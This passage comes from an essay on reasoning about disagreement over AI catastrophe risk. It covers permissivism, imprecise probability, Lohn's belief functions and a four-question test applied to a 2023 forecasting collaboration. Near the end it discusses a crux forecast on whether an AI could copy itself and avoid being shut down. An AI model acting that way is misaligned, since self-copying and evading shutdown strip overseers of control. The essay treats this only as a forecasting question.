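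If uniqueness is true and the two share all their evidence, at least one of them is wrong. They accepted the same likelihood ratio, so the mistake must have been in their starting points of 2% and 85%, and arguing about the demonstration would not reveal it. If permissivism is true, both may be rational, but each still has to apply their own standards consistently. Dorst's theorem shows that permissivism alone doesn't justify drifting in a predictable direction, because without ambiguity a person should expect such a drift to make their decisions worse.

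The evidence may also be ambiguous, with one right probability that neither the sceptic nor the believer can identify with confidence. Each person's opinion is then useful evidence to the other about what that probability is. *Persistent disagreement* notes that Richard Feldman, Hilary Kornblith and David Christensen think people should moderate their views when an equally informed and capable person disagrees. Others, including Kelly, resist this conclusion. If the sceptic and the believer met halfway, both would be at about 52%, a very large change without any new evidence about AI. That seems justified only if each has good reason to think the other is equally reliable on this question, and observers of AI rarely share enough evidence to know that.

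### Ranges, belief and plausibility

Someone who is unsure what the evidence warrants could give a range instead of one number, which philosophers call *imprecise probability*. Suppose an observer starts at 30% and can't decide whether a demonstration's q is 0.1 or 0.9. A success would put them somewhere between 32% and 68%, and a failure between 5% and 19%. The range conveys their uncertainty better than its midpoint, but it doesn't tell someone who will act at 50% what to do after a success. Either result also replaces the observer's single number with a range, so they may prefer not to see the demonstration. Dorst notes that models of this kind either fail his requirement that evidence be worth having or behave like standard Bayesian ones.

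In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, proposes a different method for assessing the risk of an AI catastrophe. The method uses *belief functions*, which separate evidence for a claim, evidence against it and ignorance. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for the claim, and *plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Lohn gives the example of a die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Lohn assigns 1/6 to evidence in favour of a star coming up, 2/6 to evidence against and 3/6 to ignorance. The belief that a star will come up is 1/6, the share in favour. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars. The probability, judged from the sides already seen, is 1/3, which is the share in favour divided by the shares for and against combined.

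A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might assign 0.25 to catastrophe, 0.75 to no catastrophe and 0 to uncertainty, which means they know all they need to know and catastrophe is improbable. They might instead assign 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which means they have almost no evidence and can't rule catastrophe out. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

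The extra questions take little effort and are worth asking. But belief and plausibility would be a poor replacement for probability, as the calculations for combining experts show. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe.

| What the rest of their confidence means | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, Dempster's rule | 0.04 | 0.04 |
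| Certainty of no catastrophe, Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |

When experts conflict, Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what remains, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. The combined belief varies by a factor of ten depending on the rule and on what the experts meant. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and varied results, and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities.

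Decisions also become harder. An insurer with a $10 million policy on a claim with a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997 could justify any reserve from $10,000 to $9.97 million. Such an answer is also hard to score afterwards. A forecaster who gives 25% to many events can check whether about a quarter of them happened, but almost any record is compatible with 0.001 and 0.997. The averaging rule, which exposes many inconsistent forecasts, doesn't apply to belief and plausibility either.

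### A test for a continuing disagreement

Two people can disagree for years because they have different priors, evidence, memories or readings of ambiguous results. Onlookers can't see most of these differences, but they can ask four questions about how each side behaves.

- Did each side state in advance what it expected? Without a record, either side can say afterwards that the result fits its view.
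- Do the rival explanations predict the same result? If they do, the result has a likelihood ratio near 1 between them, and neither side is stubborn for staying put.
- Has anyone looked for a result that would separate the explanations? A side that could run such a test cheaply and doesn't is protecting its opinion.
- When such a result came, did either side move? A side that moved less than it said it would owes an explanation.

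The 2023 collaboration on AI risk is a good test case because its participants left an unusually full record. Lohn points out that the two groups' starting medians, 0.1% and 25%, could even reflect the same belief in catastrophe, if the sceptics thought they had strong evidence against it and the concerned group thought they had almost none either way. Nobody asked the participants how much evidence they thought they had, so we don't know whether this was the case.

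Both sides do well on stating expectations, because their forecasts on the cruxes record how each answer would change their views.

The sceptics' distrust of arguments with many steps has some basis, because errors multiply. An argument with six independent steps, each 80% likely, has only a 26% chance of being right at every step. But each step would have to be about 32% likely to bring that down to 0.1%, so general caution about long arguments isn't enough to explain the sceptics' figure. Their other reason, that the world usually changes slowly, must account for much of it. The concerned group's precedent is real, since more intelligent species have driven others extinct, but none of the extinct species had designed its successor. People can reasonably disagree about how much this difference matters.

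Most results so far don't favour either view, because both groups already expected very capable AI. The best question the participants found was whether evaluators would discover before 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, and even the answer to that was expected to narrow the gap only slightly. So by their own standards, sceptics who stay near 0.1% after another mathematical breakthrough aren't ignoring evidence.

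There is little evidence on whether either side has changed its forecasts. Some concerned participants lowered theirs after seeing how governments and the public reacted, as people should when they learn something relevant. The sceptics barely changed theirs, but during the project they mostly met arguments they had already discounted, so this is weak evidence of how they would respond to a surprising result.

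The disagreement therefore passes the test so far, and the answers due by 2030 will make the test stricter. If evaluators find an AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down, a sceptic who had said this would multiply their odds by three should move to about 0.3%, and should not decide afterwards that the finding is harmless. If they don't, a concerned participant who would have raised their estimate after such a finding has to lower it. That may be harder, because there will be no particular day on which they learn that it hasn't happened.
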